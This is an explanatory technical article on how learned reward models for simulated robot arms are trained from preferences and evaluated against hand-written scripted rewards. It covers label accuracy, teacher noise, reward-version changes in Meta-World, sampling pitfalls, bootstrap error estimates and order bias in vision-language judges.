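# Testing learned reward models against scripted ground truth in simulated robot tasks

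## Reward models and how they are tested

A reward model is a learned function that scores a robot's behaviour, either at a single moment or over a whole attempt at a task. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning, where a program tries out actions, receives a number after each one (the reward) and shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a rule that produces the right rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. An engineer can write a simple function of the robot's sensors that roughly captures such a task, but a robot that maximises it will often score well without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of short clips, asked which was better, and fitted a reward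 function to the answers.

A reward function learned from human comparisons may be wrong, and it is hard to tell how wrong because nobody can directly observe the reward a person has in mind. In simulation, a researcher can write a reward function by hand, hide it from the learner, and use it in place of a person to decide the comparisons. The researcher then checks how much of it the learned model has recovered.

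### An example: pressing a button

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated Sawyer, a robot arm with a gripper. In one task, the arm has to press a button whose position varies at random. *PAWS* (2026), a paper on preference learning, uses this task and nine others from Meta-World.

Time in the simulator runs in discrete steps, 500 to an attempt (an *episode*). At each step the *state* describes the scene in 39 numbers, which McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, list: the gripper's position and how far open it is, the position and orientation of the object, the same entries for a second object (all zero here, since there is none), a copy of everything so far from the previous step, and the position of the goal. The *action* is four numbers, three for how the gripper should move and one for its fingers.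 A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions; strictly, it assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Running a policy for an episode produces a *trajectory*, the record of what happened along the way. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over that trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Yu and colleagues used 0.99 in their experiments, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

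The simulator comes with a hand-written reward for this task, the *scripted reward*. According to the formula in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), each step earns up to 2 points for bringing the gripper close to the button. Once the gripper is within 0.05 units of the button, the step earns up to 8 more points as the button approaches its pressed position. A separate yes-or-no rule, the *success check*, records whether the arm has done the task.

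A reward model for button pressing takes the same kind of input as the scripted reward, the 39 numbers of the state and the 4 of the action, and also returns one score. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learning, uses an ensemble of three small neural networks, each with three layers of 256 units, and squashes the output so that it lies between −1 and 1. The scores are arbitrary before training, and the model learns everything it knows about buttons from comparisons.

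### Learning from comparisons

The unit of comparison is the *segment*, a short stretch of states and actions cut from a trajectory. Lee and colleagues use 25-step segments in Meta-World, so a 500-step episode would contain twenty non-overlapping segments. The sum of the rewards over a segment is its *partial return*. Training then proceeds in a loop.

1. The current policy runs in the simulator, and the program stores the states and actions. An untrained policy moves the arm aimlessly and covers few states, so Lee and colleagues first train it to visit as wide a range of states as it can, with no reward for the task itself.
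2. The program draws pairs of segments from this store. It can draw them at random, or it can look for pairs on which the networks in the ensemble disagree, since a label there is likely to change the model more.
3. A judge labels each pair. The label records that one segment was better or that they were equal; if the judge cannot compare them, the program discards the pair.
4. The program adjusts the reward model until its scores agree with the labels collected so far.
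5. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy, with the reward model's scores in place of a reward from the simulator.
6. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

The repetition matters because early segments mostly show the gripper nowhere near the button. A model fitted to those alone has not been trained to distinguish a half-pressed button from a fully pressed one, which the policy's training will later require. Cao and colleagues therefore add 50 labels every 5,000 steps, or ten episodes. The loop has changed little since 2017. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to supply the labels for a simulated arm, but training still alternates between the reward model and the policy.

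Fitting the model in step 4 requires a link between scores, which are numbers, and labels, which are choices. Nearly all of this work takes the link from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\sigma^A \succ \sigma^B$ for "the judge prefers segment A to segment B". The predicted probability of that choice is

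$$\hat P[\sigma^A \succ \sigma^B]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^A_t,a^A_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^A_t,a^A_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^B_t,a^B_t)}$$

The sums are the model's partial returns for the two segments, and the probability depends only on the difference between them. Suppose that in segment A the gripper reaches the button and pushes, in segment B it drifts off to the side, and the model gives them partial returns of 4 and 2. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%. Equal partial returns give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

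The program then chooses $\hat r$ to make the labels it has seen as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^A,\sigma^B,y)}\Big(y_A\log\hat P[\sigma^A\succ\sigma^B]+y_B\log\hat P[\sigma^B\succ\sigma^A]\Big)$$

where the label $y$ is $(1,0)$ if the judge preferred A, $(0,1)$ if the judge preferred B, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie. In the example, a label in favour of A costs the model $-\log 0.88$, or about 0.13. A label in favour of B costs about 2.13, and the cheapest way to reduce that is to raise the scores along B and lower them along A. A tie pulls the two partial returns together.

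Judges sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. The plain formula doesn't account for this, because its predicted error rate approaches zero as the gap in reward widens. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a human answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and limits how much one careless label can change the model.

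Adding the same constant to the score of every step does not change the loss when the segments are equally long, because the constant cancels in the difference. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary. Its units also need not match those of the script, so a model that gives 0.7 where the script gives 9 may be perfectly good. Each label applies to a whole segment and does not show which of the 25 steps earned the preference. The model has to infer this from many overlapping comparisons, and may fail to do so.

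### Why researchers simulate the judge

Collecting human labels is slow. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took 3 to 5 seconds to label the average pair, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment. That is manageable once, but Lee and colleagues allow 10,000 or 20,000 labels for a Meta-World task and repeat each experiment ten times because reinforcement learning results vary between runs. At the contractors' pace, ten runs with the smaller budget would take one person about 80 to 140 hours for one method on one task.

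A *scripted teacher* removes this cost. It is a program that adds up the scripted reward over each segment and marks the segment with the higher total as the winner. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside human judges and called it a synthetic oracle. The current form of the practice dates from their work. As they note, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already drawn synthetic preferences from a statistical model in 2012, though for much simpler reward functions.

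The scripted reward that generates the preferences can also score the trained policy, and this second use matters more for testing. If a known function $r$ generated the preferences, a policy that has learned from them should earn a high total according to $r$, ideally about as much as a policy trained on $r$ directly. Christiano and colleagues call this quantitative evaluation. Where no such function exists, they can only watch the robot and judge how well it satisfies the person, and they concede that this is where the method would be useful in practice. The easy, exact test is therefore available only for tasks that do not need a learned reward. Its value depends on how well success on those tasks predicts success on tasks for which nobody can write a reward function.

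### Three tests

*Label accuracy* is the simplest. The researcher sets aside pairs of segments that played no part in fitting the model, sums the model's scores over each segment, and counts how often the segment with the higher sum is the labelled winner. With $N$ pairs, and $\hat R$ and $R$ for the partial returns under the model and the script,

$$\text{label accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat R^A_i-\hat R^B_i)=\operatorname{sign}(R^A_i-R^B_i)\big]$$

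The simplest way to handle ties is to leave them out, in which case guessing scores 50%. The measure ignores the size of the difference within a pair, so a pair in which one arm presses the button and the other moves aimlessly counts as much as a pair that differs by a millimetre. The score also depends on which pairs the researcher sets aside.

*Correlation with the scripted reward* needs no labels. The researcher runs both functions over the same behaviour and measures how closely their outputs move together, either step by step or summed over longer stretches. Correlation works better here than an average difference because the zero and units of the scores are arbitrary. Some coefficients measure how close the two sets of scores come to a straight-line relationship, while rank correlations measure only how well they agree on the order of the behaviours. Less formally, the researcher can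 plot both rewards along one episode and compare them by eye, as Lee and colleagues do. In the button task, such a plot can show whether the model's score jumps when the gripper makes contact, as the scripted reward does, or climbs smoothly from the start.

The most direct test of a reward model, and the one that takes the most computation, is to train a policy on it and measure the policy's scripted return or how often it passes the success check. Lee and colleagues divide the return by that of a policy trained on the scripted reward, so a score of 1 means the two policies did equally well. For button pressing, they report the success rate. Theorists prefer *regret*, the scripted return lost by following the trained policy instead of the best possible one. All these measures depend on the learning algorithm and luck as well as the reward model. If the arm fails to press the button, the model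 may have given bad scores, or the arm may never have come near enough to the button to receive good ones.

Papers often report more than one of these. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), for example, reports both the accuracy of the model's choices and the performance of a policy that learns a further task from the model's scores. For Meta-World, it uses summed scripted reward to label 2,000 comparisons for each of three training tasks.

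### Three questions

A reward model that does well on any of these tests may be called "good", which can mean at least three things. *Fidelity to the script* means that the model reproduces the hand-written function. *Usefulness for training* means that a policy trained to maximise the model's scores does the task. *Fidelity to people* means that the model gives higher scores to what a person would prefer.

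Label accuracy and correlation measure how closely a reward model matches the script on the behaviour the researcher sampled, but they are weaker evidence that the model is useful for training. A model could rank almost every held-out pair correctly yet give a very high score to a gripper that hovers just in front of the button. If hovering is rare in the sample, this mistake barely lowers the accuracy, but a policy trained to seek high scores can learn to hover there. *Event2Reward* (2026) makes a related point about its own design, in which one part of the network compares whole trajectories and another supplies the step-by-step signal for training. Accurate comparisons do not by themselves ensure that this signal is useful. A model can also differ from the script at many steps and still guide the arm to the button, because many different reward functions share the same best behaviour.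 Engineers use this fact in *reward shaping*, where they add extra terms to a reward to guide learning.

A reward model that matches the script may still not match human judgment, because the script is itself somebody's approximation. The scripted reward for button pressing depends on distances and the position of the button, with no term for speed or force. An arm that slams into the panel therefore loses no reward, and a model that copied the script perfectly wouldn't penalize it either. A person watching might object strongly. Testing for this requires labels from people. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for physical robots, uses human comparisons of recorded executions as the ground truth and measures the share of pairs on which person and model disagree. This is one minus label accuracy, with the labels coming from people instead of the script.

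A scripted reward can also depend on things a viewer cannot see. Christiano and colleagues used standard simulated tasks that penalise large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints, which do not show up in a video clip. They judged that such rewards represented human preferences poorly, so they removed the penalty before comparing human and scripted judges.

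## How simulated tasks supply the ground truth

A scripted reward is a short program, and small choices in it determine which of two segments wins a comparison. In Meta-World, the reward for pressing a button has only two parts, while the reward for carrying a puck to a goal needs all three of the parts Yu and colleagues used to build their rewards: reaching, grasping and placing.

### The pick-and-place reward, term by term

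The reward depends on the positions of the puck, the gripper and the goal, and on how far the gripper has closed. Its building block is a *tolerance*, a function that equals 1 while a distance stays within a permitted range and falls towards 0 outside it. The fall is gradual, so a small move in the right direction raises the score even when the arm is far away. Where two conditions should hold together, the program combines their tolerances $a$ and $b$ with the Hamacher product,

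$$H(a,b)=\frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

which reaches 1 only when both do and never exceeds the smaller of the two.

Reaching and grasping share one score, $G$, between 0 and 1. Each finger pad should be between 1.5 and 5 cm from the puck along the axis on which the fingers close, and the gripper should be within 0.5 cm of the puck in the other two directions. Meeting these conditions is worth half a point. Once the fingers almost exactly surround the puck, gripping it can add up to another half point.

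Placing is a single tolerance, $P$, on the distance $d$ between puck and goal, and it reaches 1 when $d$ falls to 5 cm. The whole reward for one step is

$$R=\begin{cases}H(G,P)+\mathbf 1[\text{held}]\,(1+5P) & d>0.05\\[2pt] 10 & d\le 0.05\end{cases}$$

The puck counts as held if it is within 2 cm of the gripper, it is at a height of more than 1 cm, and the gripper's reading is above zero.

Suppose $P$ is 0.1 while the puck lies at its starting point. A gripper far from the puck then earns almost nothing, and a perfect grip earns 0.1. Lifting the puck raises the reward to 1.6. The reward reaches 4 when $P$ is 0.5 and approaches 7 as the puck nears the 5 cm line. Once the puck crosses that line, the reward jumps to 10 regardless of the grip.

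### Where reward and success disagree

An arm that holds the puck just short of the goal for a whole episode can collect thousands of reward points without finishing the task. Because reward values do not directly show how successful a policy is, Yu and colleagues gave every task a separate success check. The pick-and-place check passes when the puck is less than 7 cm from the goal.

A scripted teacher that adds up rewards can prefer a segment that fails the success check to one that passes it. For example, in a failing 25-step segment, the arm might hold the puck still 8 cm from the goal and receive 6 points a step, for a total of 150. In a passing segment of the same length, it might carry the puck in from further away, averaging 3 points a step over 20 steps, and then stay at the goal for 5 steps at 10 points each, for a total of 110. A reward model that also prefers the failing segment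 is counted as correct when label accuracy is measured.

The best possible policy for this task doesn't hover, because 10 points a step beats 7. The disagreement affects comparisons between imperfect behaviours, which are most of what a teacher sees during training. In other tasks the two rules fit together better or worse, going by the thresholds that Yu and colleagues publish:

| Task | Reward reaches 10 within | Success check passes within |
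|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Push a puck | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Pick and place | 5 cm | 7 cm |
| Close a drawer | 6.5 cm | 5.5 cm |
| Press a handle | 5 cm | 2 cm |

If the code matches these figures, a robot arm could leave a handle 4 cm from its target and earn the maximum reward at every step, but still fail the task. A policy that maximised the scripted reward might then have a success rate of zero.

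Papers also differ on when the check has to pass. The original rule, which *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) follows, counts an episode as a success if the object comes close enough to the goal at any point. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts only episodes that meet the condition at the last step, on the grounds that this is closer to real use. If an arm swings the puck through the goal and then drops it, the episode is a success only under the first rule.

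### Two versions of the Meta-World rewards

The pick-and-place formula above belongs to Meta-World's second set of rewards, V2. The developers wrote V2 after users reported problems with the first set, V1, and for some time V2 replaced V1 in the software. McLean and colleagues reconstructed what changed and measured the effects.

V1 began as a single reward for moving a puck over a wall, and the developers adapted it to the other tasks by deleting steps. It prescribed a sequence: open the gripper above the object, descend, close, rise high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal and descend again. McLean and colleagues report that, for some tasks, maximising this reward would never produce a policy with a high success rate. V1 also stored whether the gripper had already closed, so a reward model that receives only the current state and action cannot reproduce V1, however many labels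 it gets.

For V2, the developers wanted rewards that depended only on the present state, had similar scales across tasks and did not dictate unnecessary movements. They also wanted PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to reach a high success rate on every task within 20 million steps. PPO succeeded roughly 90% of the time on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Where it fell short, the developers could add conditions to a task's reward until training worked. The ground truth in these tests therefore depends partly on what PPO could learn easily, and it was not derived from a description of what a person would want the arm to do.

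The scales of the two versions are far apart. In pick-and-place, the V1 reward for a single step starts slightly below zero and peaks at around 1,200, while V2 runs from 0 to 10. Researchers nevertheless copied success rates from older papers into tables of new results. McLean and colleagues reran three neural-network designs that learn ten tasks with a single policy, and set their results beside the figures in the paper that introduced the newest design, MOORE:

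| Design | Success rate in the MOORE paper | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

MOORE's apparent 17-point lead over Soft Modularization compares a score from V2 with one from V1. When both train on V2, Soft Modularization, the older design, scores slightly higher. PaCo's published score is also in doubt, because a second table by McLean and colleagues lists it as 71.6%.

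No single correction can fix such comparisons, because the change in rewards affected some algorithms much more than others. MAML, a method that trains a policy to adapt quickly to new tasks, did about equally well on both versions. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) had already attributed the gap between its baseline results and those in the original Meta-World paper to the rewritten rewards, though it acknowledged that better tuning might also have raised its numbers.

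These experiments concern policies trained directly on the scripted reward, but the problem also affects learned reward models. Two papers may report label accuracy on "Meta-World pick-and-place" even though different reward functions generated their labels. McLean and colleagues have since let users select either version, and they ask researchers to state which one they used and to run their own baselines.

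### How B-Pref turns rewards into labels

Most early work used a perfect scripted teacher, which always picks the segment with the higher partial return, however small the difference. People don't judge this reliably, so Lee and colleagues wrote a teacher for B-Pref with five adjustable flaws. This teacher handles each pair of segments in four steps.

1. *Skip.* The program adds up the scripted reward over each segment. If even the better one falls below a threshold, it discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worthwhile.
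2. *Equal.* If the two sums differ by less than a second threshold, it records a tie.
3. *Choose.* Otherwise it draws a winner at random, with odds that favour the higher reward. This step contains two of the flaws, randomness and short-sightedness.
4. *Make a mistake.* With probability $\epsilon$, it reverses the choice.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry formula with two additions:

$$P[\sigma^A\succ\sigma^B]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R^A_\gamma-R^B_\gamma)}},\qquad R_\gamma=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t$$

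Here $H$ is the number of steps in the segment. The *rationality constant* $\beta$ controls how closely the teacher's choice follows the reward. At $\beta=0$ the teacher chooses between the two segments at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the perfect teacher.

Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 for their random teacher, Stoc. The teacher's error rate then depends on the units of the reward. If one 25-step segment earns 0.1 points more per step than the other, their totals differ by 2.5 and the teacher picks the better segment 92% of the time. At 0.2 points more per step, it does so more than 99% of the time. These differences are small on a scale of 0 to 10, so the teacher errs almost only on near-ties. With V1 rewards in the hundreds, the same setting would produce hardly any errors.

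The discount $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted, or *myopic*. Unlike the discount in a policy's return, it gives later steps more weight than earlier ones. With B-Pref's value of 0.9, the first of 25 steps has 8% of the weight of the last, and the final ten steps carry about 70% of the total. The teacher therefore ranks a segment in which the arm drops the puck at the end below one in which it recovers, even if the plain sums are equal. It still uses plain sums to decide whether to skip a pair or label it equal.

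The Mistake teacher has an error rate $\epsilon$ of 0.1 for obvious and close pairs alike. Even a reward model identical to the script would therefore disagree with about a tenth of the teacher's labels. (The paper's appendix lists $\epsilon$ as 0, apparently by mistake.)

Lee and colleagues scale the thresholds for skips and ties to the current policy's performance, because fixed thresholds would not suit tasks with different reward scales. The threshold is a tenth of the total reward the policy collects, on average, over a stretch as long as the segment, so it rises as the policy improves. If the policy collects 2,000 points in a 500-step episode and segments are 25 steps long, the average segment is worth 100 points and the threshold is 10. The teacher then skips pairs in which neither segment reaches 10, or declares a tie when the sums are less than 10 apart.

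The benchmark runs six teachers. One, called Oracle, is perfect, and the other five each add a single flaw. Testing one flaw at a time shows which ones do damage. A real judge presumably has several flaws at once, and Lee and colleagues concede that perhaps none of their teachers matches human behaviour exactly.

### What B-Pref found

The benchmark has four tasks. Two are walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, for a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot called Quadruped. The other two, from Meta-World, are button pressing and Sweep Into, in which a robot arm sweeps a puck into a hole. For each combination of method and teacher, Lee and colleagues reported the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the ten runs and so keeps a few lucky or failed runs from distorting the result.

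They compared PrefPPO, their update of the approach Christiano and colleagues introduced, with PEBBLE, which learns from stored experience and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, with large gains in manipulation. Both methods did fairly well with teachers that gave correct labels, including those that skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Softening the labels, so that the model never treats one as certain, barely helped in a test on the walker.

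On Quadruped, policies did better with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the perfect one. A likely reason is that the perfect teacher has to name a winner even when two segments barely differ, so the model fits distinctions that don't matter. On the same task, choosing pairs the model was uncertain about gave better policies than choosing pairs at random, even though it produced more ties.

B-Pref scores its four tasks in two ways. For walking, the scripted reward supplies the labels and also scores the finished policy. For manipulation, the dense scripted reward supplies the labels, but the score is the share of episodes that pass Meta-World's success check. A low manipulation score can therefore mean that the model failed to recover the scripted reward, or that it recovered the reward but the reward did not lead to success. Comparison with a policy trained directly on the scripted reward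 helps distinguish these cases. If that policy succeeds and the preference-trained one fails, the scripted reward is probably not the cause.

### Labels taken from success

A researcher can avoid the mismatch by taking the labels from the success check too. A successful execution then beats a failed one, so the arm that delivers the puck beats the one that hovers, and two executions with the same outcome tie. This is the natural choice on LIBERO, a suite of simulated household manipulation tasks that signals success but has no dense scripted reward.

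These labels carry much less information, however. If a policy succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, two random executions have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$. At a success rate of 10%, only 18% of pairs have a preferred execution, and at 1% only about 2% do. A near miss ties with aimless movement because both count as failures. The comparison also has to cover whole executions, because most 25-step segments end long before the outcome is known. The model therefore has to assign credit for each label across hundreds of steps.

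Training directly on success signals faces a similar shortage. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained policies on Meta-World with the dense reward and with the success signal alone. Even with the dense reward, its method reached only 44.5% on pick-and-place, and individual runs learned the task almost perfectly or not at all. The paper left learning pick-and-place from success signals to future research, once Meta-World allowed longer episodes. Lee and colleagues used dense rewards in B-Pref partly because sparse rewards make exploration hard, so benchmark scores would reflect that difficulty as well as the quality of the preference learning.

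Dense labels therefore work well for checking whether a model can reproduce the scripted reward, since nearly every pair tests some part of it. Success labels are closer to what an engineer wants from the policy, but they require some executions that already succeed.

### Tasks, teachers and budgets in recent work

B-Pref's design remains in use. Cao and colleagues kept all four of its tasks and added two on opening and unlocking doors, plus two manipulation tasks in which the policy works from images. They ran every experiment ten times, reported interquartile means, and scored manipulation by success while a hidden scripted reward supplied the labels. Their main experiments use a teacher that always names a winner, and a separate test uses noisy labels. Label budgets vary widely even within one benchmark. Lee and colleagues allowed 500 to 2,000 labels for the walking tasks, far fewer than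 they allowed for manipulation.

Cao and colleagues study a reward model that starts from a rough prior reward and learns only a correction to it from preferences. One of their priors for manipulation penalizes two distances, from gripper to object and from object to goal. Meta-World's scripted rewards are largely built from the same distances, so this prior contains part of the scripted reward before any training on preferences. The prior may be just as useful when humans supply the preferences, but a test against the scripted reward cannot establish that. The method did better than PEBBLE with all three kinds of prior they tried, including one written by a language model, and they report that it also tolerates priors that favor the wrong behavior.

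*PAWS* departs further from B-Pref. It learns from a fixed collection of segments and gathers no new behaviour as the policy improves. Its labels come from an oracle with access to measures such as the scripted reward or a *Q-function*, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. It fits a model that predicts preferences from *advantage*, which is how much better or worse an action does than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

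This choice can reverse a label. An arm that hovers 8 cm from the goal has a negative advantage relative to the best policy at every step, because it could be moving the puck in. An arm that carries the puck by the best route has zero advantage, even while its reward is still low. A teacher that added up these advantages would prefer the second of the two segments compared earlier, while B-Pref's perfect teacher prefers the first, even though both would use the same scripted reward.

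## Accuracy on held-out preference labels

Label accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which a reward model picks the labelled winner. It depends on which pairs are held out as well as on the model. Choosing different pairs can change which of two models scores higher, even when the pairs come from only five executions (complete attempts at a task).

| Execution | Scripted return | Model 1 | Model 2 |
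|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Five executions make ten pairs. Model 1 gets one of them wrong, D against E, so its accuracy is 90%. Model 2 wrongly puts A above both B and C, so its accuracy is 80%. Yet only model 2 ranks the best execution first. A researcher who used model 1 to pick the best attempt would choose D and lose 6 points of return, while model 2 would lose nothing. Label accuracy misses this because confusing 4 with 10 costs a model no more than confusing 1 with 2. (A straight-line correlation favours model 2, a rank correlation model 1.)

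The mistake at the top is probably worse for training a policy, because a policy trained on model 1 would learn to imitate D.

### How the choice of pairs changes the result

The same two models get very different results when the researcher tests only some of the ten pairs:

| Pairs tested | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 90% | 80% |
| The six without E | 100% | 67% |
| The four with E | 75% | 100% |
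| The five with returns at least 3 apart | 80% | 100% |

A test set collected early in training resembles the second row because it contains few or no good executions. A test set that pairs a trained policy with an untrained one has mostly wide reward gaps, so almost any sensible model will do well on it. Pairs chosen because an ensemble of reward models disagrees about them are harder than average. A figure such as Event2Reward's 95% is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of reward gaps, and a table of accuracy by gap is more useful than a single average.

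Papers draw their pairs in different ways. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* samples single frames uniformly from one mixed store, so two frames may come from the same execution or different ones, any distance apart in time. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict which pairs a vision-language model (VLM) can tell apart, and favours those. On a drawer-opening task, its VLM abstained on 29.6% of queries, against 55.5% for a method that drew pairs at random. The selected pairs are more useful for training, but accuracy measured on them would not apply to random pairs.

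### Ties and missing answers

Leaving out pairs that the script scores equally is fairly harmless, since it removes the same pairs for every model under test. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, leaves them out.

Dropping pairs on which the judge has no preference is riskier, because the judge's own output then determines which pairs are scored. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a VLM from Google, to compare short videos from ten simulated manipulation tasks. The model chose the video with more of the task completed in 51.5% of pairs and the other video in 15.0%, and gave no preference in 33.5%. Its accuracy is 77% if the pairs without a preference are dropped, 68% if each earns half a point, and 52% if each counts as a failure. All three figures are defensible, but reporting only the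 first makes a judge that gives no preference on hard pairs look better than an equally skilled judge that always chooses.

Ni and colleagues also use label accuracy to choose between reward functions written by a language model. They keep the function that agrees best with the VLM's labels, so they don't have to train a policy on every candidate. In their formula, a tied label counts as half a point whichever segment the function prefers, so ties can't change which function they choose, but they lower the maximum score. If a third of the labels were ties, a perfect function would score 83%.

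### Separating test executions from training

Accuracy on held-out pairs does not show whether a model generalises to new executions if the executions in those pairs also appear in the training pairs. Suppose a model trains on four of the ten pairs above: A against B, B against C, C against D and D against E. The labels on these four pairs determine the order of all five executions, so a model could get the other six pairs right by memorising one score for each execution.

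Splitting pairs at random almost always causes this problem. A hundred executions make 4,950 pairs, and if a researcher sets aside a fifth of the pairs at random, nearly every execution in the test set will also be in the training set. The overlap can be even closer with segments, because two 25-step segments that start one step apart share 24 steps.

The solution is to split the executions before forming pairs. With 80 executions for training and 20 for testing, the researcher gets 3,160 training pairs and 190 test pairs, and has to discard the 1,600 pairs that mix the two groups. This greatly reduces the test data, though much of the discarded data was not independent evidence.

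Even a clean split tests the reward model only on the kinds of behaviour in the stored data. The policy keeps changing during training, so a model that ranks early executions well may fail on later ones. A fresh sample from the final policy is a harder and more relevant test.

### Why pairs are not independent

Each of the five executions appears in four pairs. Model 2 makes both its mistakes because it overrates A. Without A its accuracy would be 100%, and without E it would be 67%. A formula that treats the ten pairs as independent observations will therefore usually give too narrow a margin of error.

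Resampling the executions gives a better estimate, by a method statisticians call the bootstrap.

1. Draw five executions at random from the five, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Form every pair of different executions in the draw and calculate the accuracy.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

For model 1, about 58% of the draws lack at least one of D and E, and in these its accuracy is 100%. The 90% figure therefore depends on D and E both being in the sample. To compare two models, the researcher should score both on each draw and record the difference, because both are tested on the same easy and hard executions. Executions from one trained policy also tend to be similar, so with several training runs it is safer to resample the runs as well.

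For larger tests that use every pair, there is a useful approximation:

$$\text{standard error}\approx\frac{2s}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of executions, and $s$ is the standard deviation, across executions, of the share of each execution's pairs that the model gets right. With 100 executions, 80% accuracy and an $s$ of 15 percentage points, the standard error is 3 points. Treating the 4,950 pairs as independent would give 0.6 points, making differences between models look reliable when they are mostly due to chance.

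The number of labels can far exceed the number of executions they come from. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a VLM compares 100 images from each simulated environment in both orders, producing 10,000 labels per environment. In Meta-World, the 100 images come from just two executions. The labels can provide a detailed picture of how the VLM handles those two, but little evidence of how its accuracy varies across executions.

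Rankings raise the same issue on a smaller scale. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a VLM ranks three, four or five frames at a time, which gives three, six or ten pairs. If it misplaces one frame out of five, up to four of the ten pairs are wrong at once.

### Presentation order

A reward model scores each segment separately, so the order of the segments doesn't matter, but a VLM that sees both at once can favour one because of its position. Wu and colleagues found that, with a prompt from earlier work, their VLM disproportionately chose the later candidate and sometimes attributed details of one image to the other. They report that having the VLM analyse each candidate alone before comparing them largely removes both problems.

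In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, at least 80% of the VLM's choices in every Meta-World environment favoured the second image. This limits how accurate the labels could be. When every pair appears in both orders, the second image is the right answer half the time. A judge that picks it 80% of the time can be right on at most 50% of all pairs by choosing the second image and 20% by choosing the first, or 70% in total. (The limit shifts somewhat if the pairs it declines are unbalanced.)

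Testing only one order can hide the bias. In a recording of a successful execution, the later frame usually shows more progress. If the program also presents it second, a judge that always answers "second" will score close to 100%. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) guards against this with a balanced test set, in which each answer is correct for half of the pairs. Asking about every pair twice, once in each order, is more informative because it shows which answers depend on the order. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a non-robotics benchmark in which language models propose research ideas, accepts a winner only if the judge picks it in both orders. It counts the two answers as one observation, since counting them separately would double the apparent sample size.

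### Correcting for wrong labels

Sometimes the test labels themselves contain errors. Suppose each label names the wrong winner with probability $e$, whatever the pair, and the model agrees with the script on a share $a^*$ of pairs. The model matches a label when both are right, or when both are wrong, since there are only two possible winners. The measured accuracy $a$ is therefore

$$a=a^*(1-e)+(1-a^*)e$$

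and solving for the true accuracy gives

$$a^*=\frac{a-e}{1-2e}$$

If 10% of labels are wrong and the model matches 82% of all labels, its true accuracy is $(0.82-0.1)/0.8$, or 90%. The correction also divides the margin of error by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. A margin of 3 points becomes 3.75 when 10% of labels are wrong and 7.5 when 30% are. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

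The assumption holds by construction for the Mistake teacher that Lee and colleagues built for B-Pref. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of noise, at error rates including 30%. Its method drops training labels to which the current reward model assigns a very low probability, and reverses the least likely ones. This may well help in training, but researchers should not clean the test labels in the same way, because removing labels that contradict the model's predictions raises its accuracy whether or not those labels were wrong.

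The formula fails when errors cluster on close pairs, as they usually do with people and VLMs. If a judge labels 80 clear pairs correctly and guesses on 20 nearly tied ones, about 10% of the labels will be wrong. A model that also gets the clear pairs right and half of the close ones has a true accuracy of 90% and will match about 90% of the labels, but the formula raises this to 100%. Estimating the error rate separately for each gap size avoids the mistake, though for the close pairs here it would only show that the labels are useless.

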